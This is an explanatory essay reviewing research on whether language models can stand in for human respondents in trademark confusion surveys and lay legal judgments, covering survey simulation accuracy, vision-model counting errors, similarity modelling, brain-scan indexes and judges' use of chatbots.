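*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated people with real individuals, using ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The baseline is a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers correctly, and the best of four models tied with it. On the international questions, the table got 38.8 percent right, while models giving a single answer got 17 to 25 percent.

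A table of most common answers would miss a confused minority too, so losing to the table doesn't by itself make a model useless for measuring confusion. However, the table also did better when the benchmark compared the probabilities that it and the models assigned to people's actual answers.

The models predicted overall percentages much better than individuals' answers, especially when they stated a distribution directly. They predicted differences between groups poorly. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group that held a view most strongly in half of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10 percent of its American predictions.

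These four models are no longer the newest, but greater capability doesn't obviously solve the problem. Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and Bang, Kim and Min found that GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated party differences too.

Models predict a person's survey answers better when given some of that person's other answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models people's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 others. Always choosing the most common answer got 47 percent right. The best model got 52 percent without any training on the survey, fairly close to the 58 percent from a statistical model trained on about 960 people from the same survey.

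### Which early failures remain

In 2023, ChatGPT rated social and political groups from 0 to 100 while playing the roles of 7,530 real participants in American election surveys. Its average ratings were fairly close to the real averages, but its individual ratings varied less from person to person than the real ones. Nearly half of the statistical links between people's traits and their ratings differed significantly from the real links, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave noticeably different ratings after OpenAI updated the model.

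Simulated answers still vary too little. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 play 2,012 participants in a Singaporean survey, 30 times each. On a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10, real people rated benefits fraud 2.5 on average. The simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated person gave the strictest answer. Ku and colleagues report that their statistical model also produced too little variation, slightly less than two of the three language models did, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

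In a series of tests by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, the accuracy of simulated results depended heavily on the topic. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared several OpenAI models with 1,500 American adults. The best model was off by an average of 4 points on approval of Donald Trump. On a new question about zoning rules, 28 percent of people wanted to limit the rules, 43 percent wanted to keep them and 29 percent didn't know. The model's figures were 59, 41 and 0 percent.

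Simulated answers were even less accurate on brand questions. *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) compared 1,519 adults' answers about coffee with GPT-5's simulations of the same people and found an average error of 19.8 points. Every simulated person had heard of Dunkin', compared with 87 percent of real people, and 92 percent said they had bought its coffee in the past year, compared with 47 percent of real people. GPT-5 also overestimated awareness of Peet's, a less widely known chain, by 25.5 points. This is the most worrying of the Verasight results for trademark work, because simulated people who recognize too many brands would probably show too much confusion in an Eveready survey.

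Adding people's real coffee habits to the prompt cut the error on Starbucks' prices from 20 points to 9. But newer models were still less accurate on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was off by 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. Morris and colleagues' more elaborate simulated public was within about 2 points on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, but was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a recent US military strike in Venezuela.

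Missing "don't know" answers look easier to fix. In that study, the prompt told GPT-5.4 to expect 18 to 35 percent "don't know" answers on obscure policy questions. An instruction like this can bring those answers back, but the researcher then supplies part of the result. That would be hard to defend in a confusion survey, where the share of respondents who don't know is itself in dispute.

Simulations also still misrepresent subgroups, although not always in the same direction. In the study by Morris and colleagues, simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, whereas other studies found exaggerated differences. They may have been too alike because separate statistical models filled in each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote, which may have produced too many people with mismatched views.

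### What a nearly free estimate is good for

Even so, an estimate as informative as 20 to 50 interviews is useful when it costs almost nothing. Before paying for a survey of 400 people, a lawyer mainly wants to know whether confusion is likely to be near zero, near the 15 to 25 percent that courts look for, or far above that. A small human pilot would also give only a rough answer. Morris and Leff, who are otherwise critical, accept that simulated data may help with pilot tests of political surveys on well-established topics.

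A simulator can also supplement a pilot instead of replacing it. With the right weights, combining *n* independent interviews with a simulator worth *r* interviews gives an estimate as good as one from *n* + *r* interviews. Bang and colleagues tested this on surveys not used to set the weights. Adding the simulator to 20 real respondents was equivalent to having 43, but adding it to 100 was equivalent to having only 123, so the relative benefit shrinks quickly as the human sample grows.

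These figures all come from opinion questions, and the coffee results suggest that a model could be much less useful for questions about brands. However, net confusion might be easier to predict than either group's share. If a model overestimates confusion by 9 points for both the disputed product and the control, the errors cancel in the subtraction. If the typical error is 9 points for each group and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in net confusion would be 5.7 points. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 12.7 points, nearly as large as the 15-point result in the Ever-Ready example.

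## Can a model perceive and be confused as a shopper is?

Most tests of simulated respondents use opinion questions, such as whether people approve of a president. A confusion survey records mistakes instead. A model could predict opinions well and still fail to predict shoppers' mistakes.

Confusion also involves more than one mental process. In a 2023 article in The Trademark Reporter, Mark Bartholomew, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues list perception, memory, reasoning and emotion among those that may contribute. For the shopper who thinks the battery company makes the Ever-Ready lamp, four steps matter most. She notices the name on the lamp, remembers the batteries, finds the two names alike, and infers that one company makes both products. She could avoid the mistake if any step went differently, for example if she spotted the hyphen or had never heard of the batteries. A model that gives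 the same answer without similar steps may be wrong about the next product.

### Noticing what is on the package

Shoppers sometimes miss a small difference between a lookalike and the original. Models that read images also miss such differences, and on familiar subjects they miss them far more often than people do.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They showed the logos on realistic cars and shoes and asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the stripes, circles or other parts. The models answered every question about unaltered images correctly, but averaged 6 percent accuracy on the altered logos. Across the full benchmark, which also covered animals, flags and board games, about three-quarters of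 the models' answers on altered images matched the familiar version.

Newer models do better but still make this mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images, mostly of things other than logos. Each pair has an ordinary picture and one with parts added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears. Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds, and the researchers took the majority answer.

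| Who counted | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority answer) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

In 77 percent of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number, so they were not simply bad at counting. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes and the models at first had to answer without reasoning. But letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy by only about 4 points.

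A model that counts three stripes on a shoe with four is relying on its knowledge of Adidas over the picture, much as a hurried shopper might. But a person can count four stripes correctly, still believe that Adidas made the shoe, and be counted as confused in a survey. A simulated shopper that also names Adidas may do so because the model missed the fourth stripe, which people rarely miss when they look for a few seconds.

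The models in *CounterCount* missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about 65 percent of removals, compared with 22 to 36 percent of additions. If models overlook missing features on packaging too, they will report too much confusion in a control group that sees the product without the disputed feature, so net confusion will come out too low.

### Remembering the older brand

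Models recall famous brands so readily that they can report seeing things that aren't in the picture. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on logos that contained no words. The models reported visible text in 53 to 66 percent of cases. For example, when shown the McDonald's arches without any letters, they reported the text "McDonald's".

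Most shoppers could also name the company behind those arches. The difficulty comes with obscure brands. A model may connect Maypo cereal with MAEPOE snack bars every time, although nobody in the human survey did. GPT-5 similarly overestimated brand awareness in the coffee survey.

People's memories also vary, and a confusion rate depends on that variation. Sessions with one model all draw on the same training, so unless the prompts differ in ways that change the responses, either nearly all of the simulated shoppers will know a brand or nearly none will.

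### Comparing names and packages

The evidence for models is most favourable when the task is comparison. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations were. The models' ratings correlated with people's for pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, taste and timbre, and reproduced the colour wheel. The models received only text, such as a hex code for a colour. The result therefore shows how much a model can learn about perception from text, which may be all a simulated respondent needs.

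*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared four GPT models' ratings of sensory strength with people's. Larger models matched people more closely, but all four differed from people significantly more than people differed from one another.

Market researchers ran an early test with 21 car brands, comparing how GPT-4 and people judged which of two brands was more like a third. GPT-4's similarity ratings gave the same answer as people's ratings for 81.5 percent of these triplets, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers instead asked people to name the most similar brand, the answers agreed with people's ratings 81.3 percent of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as close to the human ratings as people's own answers to a differently worded question. But the test measured similarity of image, and people can see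 two brands as similar, such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, without being confused about who makes them.

A study of rocks comes closer to predicting mistakes. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They used the ratings to build a map in which similar rocks lie close together, then used the map to predict how people in an earlier experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten types, including which types people had mistaken for which. GPT-4o's map explained 89.5 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5 percent for a map built from human similarity ratings.

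The human map was at a disadvantage because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. When the researchers added more information about each rock, the two maps did almost equally well, at 92.8 and 92.1 percent. Two of the other models did worse than the human map. Even so, GPT-4o's ratings clearly contained information about which rocks people mix up.

Turning similarity into a rate of mistakes took more than the ratings. In the simplest version of the researchers' formula, the similarity of two items a distance *d* apart is

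*s* = exp(−*c* × *d*),

and the chance that someone puts an item in a category is that category's share of the item's total similarity to all the categories. The number *c* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and Sanders and colleagues estimated it from people's actual answers.

Suppose a shopper knows both an original brand and its lookalike, and the two are one unit apart on the map. When she picks up the lookalike, the formula gives the chance that she takes it for the original as exp(−*c*)/(1 + exp(−*c*)), which is 27 percent if *c* is 1 and 5 percent if *c* is 3. The model's similarity ratings are the same in both cases. They might rank ten lookalikes from most to least confusing, but a court needs to know whether the worst of them confuses 27 percent of shoppers or 5 percent, and only human data can show that.

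Models can also match people's average ratings while differing from them on which items are alike. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. The models' average ratings often tracked people's well, but the models diverged more from people on which sentences they treated as similar, particularly for idioms and recent slang. Using a 31-billion-parameter model instead of a 9-billion-parameter one from the same family made little difference. The study didn't test trademarks, but its findings may be relevant to new brand names, which are also unfamiliar uses of language.

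### Inferring something from what they see

A shopper who notices that two products look alike still has to infer who makes them. She might reason that a soda company could easily sell juice, or that nobody would dare copy a famous label without permission. A related study of visual design tests whether models draw the same conclusions as people from the same pictures.

In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) gave models 78 tasks from 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs, such as app screens and illustrations. GPT-4.1's most popular option matched people's in 53 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.2's in 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Detailed personas did no better than generic ones. When GPT-4.1 answered as one person at a time, its results differed significantly from people's in 91 percent of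 tasks, compared with 44 percent when it wrote answers for a whole audience.

Kuric and colleagues conclude that models misrepresent how people perceive designs. The choices alone don't establish this, because a model could perceive a design exactly as people do and still prefer a different one. The researchers also had no second human sample, and with about 70 people per study, a repeat might have produced a different winner in the closer contests. All three researchers work at UXtweak, the company whose platform hosted the human studies.

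The explanations are stronger evidence. People tended to describe what a design as a whole suggested to them, or how it made them feel. The models often praised a single element in general terms, sometimes a button that was identical in every option. People complained about unfamiliar wording, while the models took it at face value. That last difference is a bad sign for using models in a confusion survey, which depends on people misunderstanding things. An expert who coded the models' answers by the reasons given would also be sorting reasons that shoppers don't give.

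### Knowing too much

Even if a model saw and compared products as shoppers do, it might draw on facts that shoppers don't know. In 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models simulate people estimating general-knowledge quantities. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave far more accurate answers than real people did, which the paper called a "hyper-accuracy distortion."

A language model can understate confusion in a trademark survey if its training data identifies the maker of the disputed product. Suppose a human survey finds that 25 percent of the test group and 10 percent of the control group are confused, for a net of 15 points. A model reproduces these people's answers exactly, except that in 60 percent of its sessions it correctly names the maker from its training data. Confusion in its test group falls to 10 percent (0.4 × 25). The control product has a made-up name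 that isn't in the training data, so the control figure stays at 10 percent and net confusion falls to zero. The control group can't correct for this error because the error affects only the test group.

Models are bad at setting knowledge aside on request, so telling one to answer as an ordinary shopper who doesn't know such things may not work. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned their models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered images rose only from 49.5 to 53.8 percent. Li and colleagues told models to report only text they could actually read, but the models kept naming the brands behind wordless logos. In both experiments, the models would have been more accurate if they had ignored what they knew. A model simulating shoppers has to ignore what it knows in order to make mistakes as often as people do.

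Richer descriptions of the person may not be enough either. Park and colleagues' digital twins had them and still maximised profit more than real people do. Stating in the prompt that many shoppers get this question wrong would supply part of the result the study is meant to measure. Inventing a product that is absent from every model's training data is a better solution, but the model would still have more information about the older brand than many shoppers do.

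### Why Eveready and Squirt surveys would fail differently

These findings suggest that simulations of the two main survey formats would go wrong for different reasons. This is an inference from tests of other tasks, and none of the experiments above tested it directly.

The answers in an Eveready survey depend on what respondents remember, so a model's memory could make the estimate of confusion too low or too high. If the model recognises the later product, it may correctly name the maker, which would understate confusion. If the product is new but resembles an obscure brand, the model may name a brand that few shoppers would recall, which would overstate it. The error should therefore depend on how well known each brand is. A simulated survey on FANTA juice might be about right because nearly everyone knows Fanta, while one on MAEPOE snack bars would probably give a far too high estimate.

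Memory of the brands matters less in a Squirt survey, where the result depends more on how carefully respondents compare the products and how they react to the question. The women in Chicago answered from their impression of radio advertisements, whereas a model that receives the two names as text can compare them letter by letter. In a lineup like the one in the BillFloat case, people had to remember their impression of the SmartBiz website while viewing four other sites, but a model can look back at the first site at any point. Both differences would tend to make the model's measured confusion too low.

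The wording of a Squirt question could instead lead a model to overstate confusion, since it can hint at a connection. Bartholomew and colleagues cite an appeals court that criticised the format for this. A model might follow the hint more often than people do, or might recognise the question as a trademark survey and give the answer it associates with such surveys. So the error in a simulated Squirt survey should depend mainly on how similar the products are and how the question is phrased.

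If this is right, a model's success with one survey format is little evidence that it will succeed with the other. An expert who showed that a model predicts Squirt surveys well would still have little reason to trust it on an Eveready survey about a brand that one buyer in five recognises.

### Measuring similarity in the brain

Bartholomew and colleagues propose a different way to avoid asking people leading questions, by measuring how their brains respond to the products. Their method relies on repetition suppression, which is the brain's weaker response to something the second time someone sees it. If a lookalike weakens the response to the original almost as much as the original does, the visual system is treating the two as nearly the same.

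The researchers tested this with Reese's peanut butter cups and OxiClean detergent. Participants in a brain scanner saw each product image for 0.8 seconds. In the key trials, a competing product appeared just before Reese's or OxiClean. The participants' only task was to press a button when an image was upside down, which kept them attentive without revealing the study's purpose. The researchers then put each product on a scale where 1 is the effect of showing the original twice and 0 is the effect of the least similar competitor.

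They also wrote three surveys about the same products, one slanted towards the trademark owner, one towards the accused company, and one neutral. The brain index agreed closely with the neutral survey and poorly with the slanted ones. *From scanner to court* (2023), the original scientific paper, reports that the index detected the slant replicably. Bartholomew and colleagues acknowledge that they made the slant more obvious than it would be in most surveys submitted to a court.

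Scanning cost about $20,000, or roughly $1,025 per person, which implies about 20 participants. Its great advantage over a language model is that the participants are people, so they overlook what people overlook. They also can't be led by a question, because they aren't asked any.

But the index covers only the comparison step. Bartholomew and colleagues say that no scan can currently detect confusion. The index also doesn't give a percentage of confused buyers, and its values depend on which competitors the researchers include. Adding a less similar candy would move the zero point and raise the score of every other competitor.

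They therefore recommend the index as a check on surveys. Scans and surveys are unlikely to share the same biases, so agreement between them makes both more credible. A model's similarity ratings could serve the same purpose for much less money, and the rock study suggests that a good model can get the order of similarity about right. But its agreement with a survey would be weaker evidence than a scan's, because the model learned from what people write and may share some of their biases.

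### Can AI shoppers be confused?

Some shoppers now ask an AI system to choose and buy products for them. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* argues that this removes the basis of trademark law. When Claude or ChatGPT does the shopping, the article says, "It does not mistake one running shoe for another." It chooses using reviews and other data. On this argument, a brand owner has no case because no human has been confused. The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests.

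Models can identify a familiar brand or design that isn't there. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, models answered fewer than one in five questions about altered shoe logos correctly, and often described the familiar design instead. Li and colleagues warn that an emblem resembling Chanel's could lead a model to treat an imitation as a luxury product. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), a benchmark for removing trademarks from AI-generated pictures, uses models to judge brand similarity and had to measure how often they named a brand that the picture did not support.

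None of these tests involved shopping, so they don't show how often an AI shopper would buy the wrong thing. An agent on a retail site can usually read the seller's name and the model number, so it might avoid most visual mistakes. But text can mislead it too. If people who mistook the Ever-Ready lamp for an Eveready product wrote reviews praising "Eveready's lamp", an agent that relied on those reviews could make the same mistake.

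A person is still involved when an agent does the shopping, because someone asks for the product and usually receives and uses it. Suppose a woman asks for a lamp, and the agent picks the Ever-Ready one because it is cheap and well reviewed. Even if the agent knows exactly who imports the lamp, she may see the name, think of her batteries, and credit or blame the wrong company for how well it works. Trademark law has always been concerned with that mistake, and a survey of people could still measure it.

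An expert would have to test the agent to find out how often it makes mistakes. Its resemblance to a human shopper would then no longer matter, because its own errors would determine what gets bought.

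## Do models reproduce lay judgments on legal questions, and do courts accept them?

Likelihood of confusion is one of many legal questions that depend on what ordinary people think. Others include whether someone acted carelessly, whether a customer agreed to a fee, and what a word in an insurance policy means. Researchers have compared language models with people on several of these questions and reached very different conclusions. Changing the facts moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's in some experiments, but merely rewording the question reversed the models' answers in others.

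### Three experiments repeated with models

Arbel (2025) reported the more favourable results in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Arbel, a law professor, repeated three published experiments on lay judgment with up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Only some sessions included a persona prompt, which gave a name, demographic details and a short personality sketch.

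Arbel's experimental subjects were separate sessions with the models. Each session started with no memory of the others, so a session given one version of a story couldn't take account of the answers to another. A model given both versions together may infer what the researcher is comparing and adjust its answers to fit. Separating the sessions makes this a sound experiment on the model, although the sessions still aren't a sample of people.

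The first experiment, originally by Christopher Jaeger, is about negligence. Jaeger gave 99 people stories about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. The stories varied in how many people usually took the precaution (10 or 90 percent) and whether it was cheap or expensive. Law textbooks emphasise weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent and treat common practice only as evidence. Jaeger's participants cared much more about common practice.

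In the second experiment, which Roseanna Sommers designed, a customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it away. In one version the shop clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other the clerk lies about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more in that version. The usual legal view is that a lie about something important to the buyer undermines consent.

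| Change in the story | What respondents rated | Effect on people | Effect on models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | Negligence (21-point scale) | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| Precaution cheap instead of expensive | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.1 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| Lie about points instead of product | How much the lie mattered (1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie about points instead of product | Consent (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

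The models got the direction of all four effects right, including where lay opinion differs from the textbooks, but they were much less accurate about the sizes. They roughly doubled the effect of common practice, quadrupled the effect of cost, and showed only a third of the effect on consent. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters.

Common practice also outweighed cost by less in the models' judgments than in people's. It affected people's judgments about 4.5 times as much as cost did, but the ratio for the models was 2.2 with personas and only 1.3 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that did not put common practice first. Perhaps the models absorbed the textbook view along with the lay one. Arbel also suggests that people may really care about cost and that Jaeger's study was too small to detect it. That can't fully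 explain the difference, because the 95 percent confidence interval for people's cost effect stops at about 2.6 points, well below the models' 4.4.

The simulated consent ratings differed between the two versions in the same direction as people's ratings, but they would still mislead a lawyer. People's average rating was 3.7 after the lie about the product and 4.7 after the lie about points, on either side of the scale's midpoint. The simulated averages were 2.1 and 2.4. A lawyer relying on the simulation would conclude that people clearly think the customer in the second version did not consent, when on balance they think the customer did. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to find consent where someone has lied.

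Net confusion is also a difference between two versions, so the same errors would matter in a trademark survey. If the true figure were 15 points, a simulation that exaggerated it as much as the models exaggerated the effect of common practice would give 29. One that understated it as much as they understated the consent effect would give 5. A trademark owner would probably sue if the result were 29 points and give up if it were 5.

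Choosing the most accurate model would not solve this, because the best model differed by question. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence, but Grok-4-Fast did on consent. Seven of the eight models got the direction of the consent effect right, and Arbel reports that this is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.035). However, that calculation assumes the models are independent, and Bang and colleagues found that models from different companies make mostly the same errors.

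Memorisation could also explain some of the success. Jaeger and Sommers published their results years before these models came out. Using separate sessions doesn't rule this out, because every session can draw on the same memorised finding, such as that people blame anyone who skips a common precaution. The models clearly didn't copy the published numbers, since their own were so different, but they may have memorised the direction of the results. Arbel accepts that such leakage is possible.

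### Predicting what ordinary words mean

Courts often interpret a contract or statute by its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict that understanding, using 138 short insurance disputes that each depend on a word or phrase with unclear limits. In one, Steve's policy covers "accessories", and a minor accident damages the GPS system in his car. For an earlier study, more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had said whether the policyholders were covered, giving about 30 answers per dispute.

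The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 open models, ranging from the very small GPT-2 to two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Some were trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions. None was a leading model by 2025. The researchers chose them deliberately, to test some judges' and scholars' claim that models understand ordinary meaning because they are trained on so much ordinary text.

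They asked the model about each dispute in nine ways. The simplest question was whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Another reversed the options to "no or yes", and a third was whether the policyholder was *not* covered. In four more, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. The last two had lettered options, one in each order.

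A model reached the same conclusion all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Asking the two large Llama models whether they agreed that someone was *not* covered, instead of covered, changed the share of disputes they judged covered by about 45 percentage points. Six of the 15 models hardly responded to the facts, giving the same answer to the simplest question in at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

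Requiring the same judgment on all nine versions is a severe test, though. In one version, the model must say whether it *disagrees* that someone is *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 was more consistent than the overall result suggests, reaching the same judgment on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 disputes. But awkward wording doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because the models were still unanimous only a third of the time after the researchers set aside the four most troublesome versions.

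To compare the models with people, the researchers used the probabilities that the models assigned to "covered" and "not covered". The table shows results for some of the models, each with the question that suited it best. R² is the proportion of the variation in people's answers across disputes that the model's probabilities account for. The last column shows how often the model predicted the majority's answer.

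| Model | R² | Majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, text prediction only | 0.25 | 69% |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 62% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | 61% |

These figures overstate how well the models predict human answers, because the researchers used those answers to set each model's cutoff between "covered" and "not covered". But a share based on 30 people has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would have an R² below 1.

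GPT-4 was also too sure of itself. Let *D* be its probability for "covered" minus its probability for "not covered", which runs from −1 to 1. If GPT-4's probabilities matched public opinion, the share of people answering "covered" would be

0.5 + 0.5*D*.

The slope was 0.26 instead of 0.5. As GPT-4 went from a certain no to a certain yes, the share of people who said "covered" rose by only about 52 points instead of 100. GPT-4 often gave a nearly certain answer where people were divided. The same weakness would be serious in a trademark survey, because a finding of 20 percent confusion means that people disagree.

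GPT-4 sometimes confidently gave an answer that most people did not share. In one scenario, an artist fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "Escape of Water" from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 percent of people agreed. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub, but most people may have noticed that the tub leaked paint rather than water.

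Newer models seem less sensitive to how a question is worded. In a follow-up described by Purushothama and colleagues, Petersen and colleagues collected new human answers and tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, rewording the question changed its answers relatively little, but they still didn't match people's answers closely.

### Do these results conflict?

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Arbel's first two experiments test whether a change in the facts moves the average answer in the right direction. The insurance test measures whether a model can predict how people will divide on each of a series of disputes. A model's answers could reflect people's tendency to blame those who ignore common precautions and still predict poorly what share of people would blame a particular driver.

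Tests of direction are also easier to pass. A model that picks the correct side of a two-sided question 83 percent of the time, as GPT-4 did at best, would get three unrelated questions right 57 percent of the time (0.83³). A short run of successes therefore doesn't show that it would do well on 138 questions. Arbel also mainly varied the personas, not the wording of the questions, so it isn't clear how well the results would hold up under the kind of rewording that caused problems for the older models.

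To simulate a confusion survey, a model has to predict both the effect of changing one feature, as in Arbel's experiments, and the share of people confused by a particular pair of products.

How accurate a model has to be depends partly on what a court would use instead. In a study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Martínez compared GPT-4 with lay people on questions of ordinary meaning from real American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of the questions, and Martínez argues that courts do no better. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Martínez's comparison seems fair for a judge who would otherwise rely on intuition, but it is less relevant to a trademark case, where either side can commission a survey of real buyers.

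### Which people does the model resemble?

A model that imitates human judgment well may still imitate the wrong group of people. Arbel's third experiment addresses this, because Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had originally put the same questions to lay people and to legally trained people from Harvard and Yale. In the scenario, a consumer is promised, in a flyer and aloud, that there will be no fee, then learns that each payment carries a $2.99 fee, which the fine print allows. Respondents rated how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people saw more consent than the legally trained respondents did and thought enforcement more likely.

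All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Lay people and lawyers both gave the same order, so it doesn't show which group the models resemble. Five models' average ratings were closer to those of lay people, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers', but this split could easily be chance. Persona prompts moved six of the eight models closer to the lay ratings. Even with personas, the models on average rated the fee less fair than lay people did.

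Lawyers don't all judge alike either. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated an experiment on judicial decisions with GPT-4o, the model ignored how sympathetic a party was, as law students had done, whereas federal judges had taken it into account. Someone who thinks judges should disregard sympathy may prefer GPT-4o's decisions, but those decisions would poorly predict a real judge's.

In trademark law, the same issue arises with tools that rate how distinctive a name is. American courts sort names into five categories, known as the Abercrombie spectrum after a 1976 case:

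- A generic name is the common word for the product, such as "Salt" for sodium chloride, and gets no protection.
- A descriptive name describes a feature of the product, and gets protection only once the public associates it with one source.
- A suggestive name hints at a quality of the product.
- An arbitrary name is an ordinary word with no connection to the product.
- A fanciful name is an invented word, and gets the strongest protection.

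In 2024, Adarsh, Ash and colleagues trained language models to predict distinctiveness, mainly using case files from the US trademark office. Models trained on these records learn how the office treats names, which may differ from how shoppers see them.

In *Label-Free Distinctiveness*, Xu and Ashley (2025) instead had models rank names on a continuous scale of distinctiveness. They started with 95 real or textbook-style examples that legal experts had labelled, and hid the labels from the models. For each name, GPT-4o invented five products, one intended to fit each legal category. "Salt" was supposed to be generic for salt substitutes, descriptive for skincare with natural ingredients, suggestive for ocean-themed clothing, arbitrary for cloud storage and fanciful for energy drinks. The last example can't be right, because a fanciful name has to be an invented word.

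The researchers then turned comparisons between pairs of these invented examples into scores, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. If two examples have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that the first wins is

e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

In 987 of the 1,187 comparisons, the researchers counted the example in the higher category as the winner. Models judged only the other 200, which linked different names. This method nearly guaranteed that the invented examples would rank in order from generic to fanciful, as they did.

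In the more meaningful test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 compared each of the 95 examples with the five invented products for the same name. The researchers then placed each example between the strongest product it beat and the weakest one it lost to. The resulting ranking correlated at about 0.72 with the experts' labels, so the models picked up much of what the experts meant by distinctiveness.

No consumers took part, however, so the result doesn't support Xu and Ashley's suggestion that the method could be an alternative to consumer surveys. A trained lawyer can work out the answers to textbook exercises from the name and the product, but whether the public treats a disputed name as a brand can also depend on years of advertising. A category label can't show what share of people see a name such as PRETZEL CRISPS as a brand, or why two human surveys about it produced different results.

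### Judges who have asked a chatbot

Some judges have consulted models. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, describe two opinions by Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. The first, from 2024, was in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether the installation counted. ChatGPT answered that it could. Newsom wrote separately from the court, which did not need to settle the question to decide the case.

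Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom wanted to know what "physically restrained" means in the federal sentencing guidelines. He put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The thirty answers differed in wording but shared a core idea, the use of tangible force on someone through bodily contact or a device. The variation reassured Newsom. He wrote that the ideal measure of ordinary meaning would be a survey of every living speaker of American English, which would also produce varied answers with a common core.

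But thirty answers from three models differ from thirty answers from the public, because repeating a question shows how much a model's wording varies, and that variation need not resemble the variation between people. A model asked for a definition may also repeat what dictionaries and other texts say about a word, which may differ from how people use it. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that this is largely what happens. A better imitation of Newsom's ideal survey would have described the facts and asked what share of people would call them physical restraint.

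Newsom warned that models can invent information, that lawyers could adjust their questions or try different models until they got the answer they wanted, and that people with little internet access are underrepresented in the training data. He described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries, not a replacement for them.

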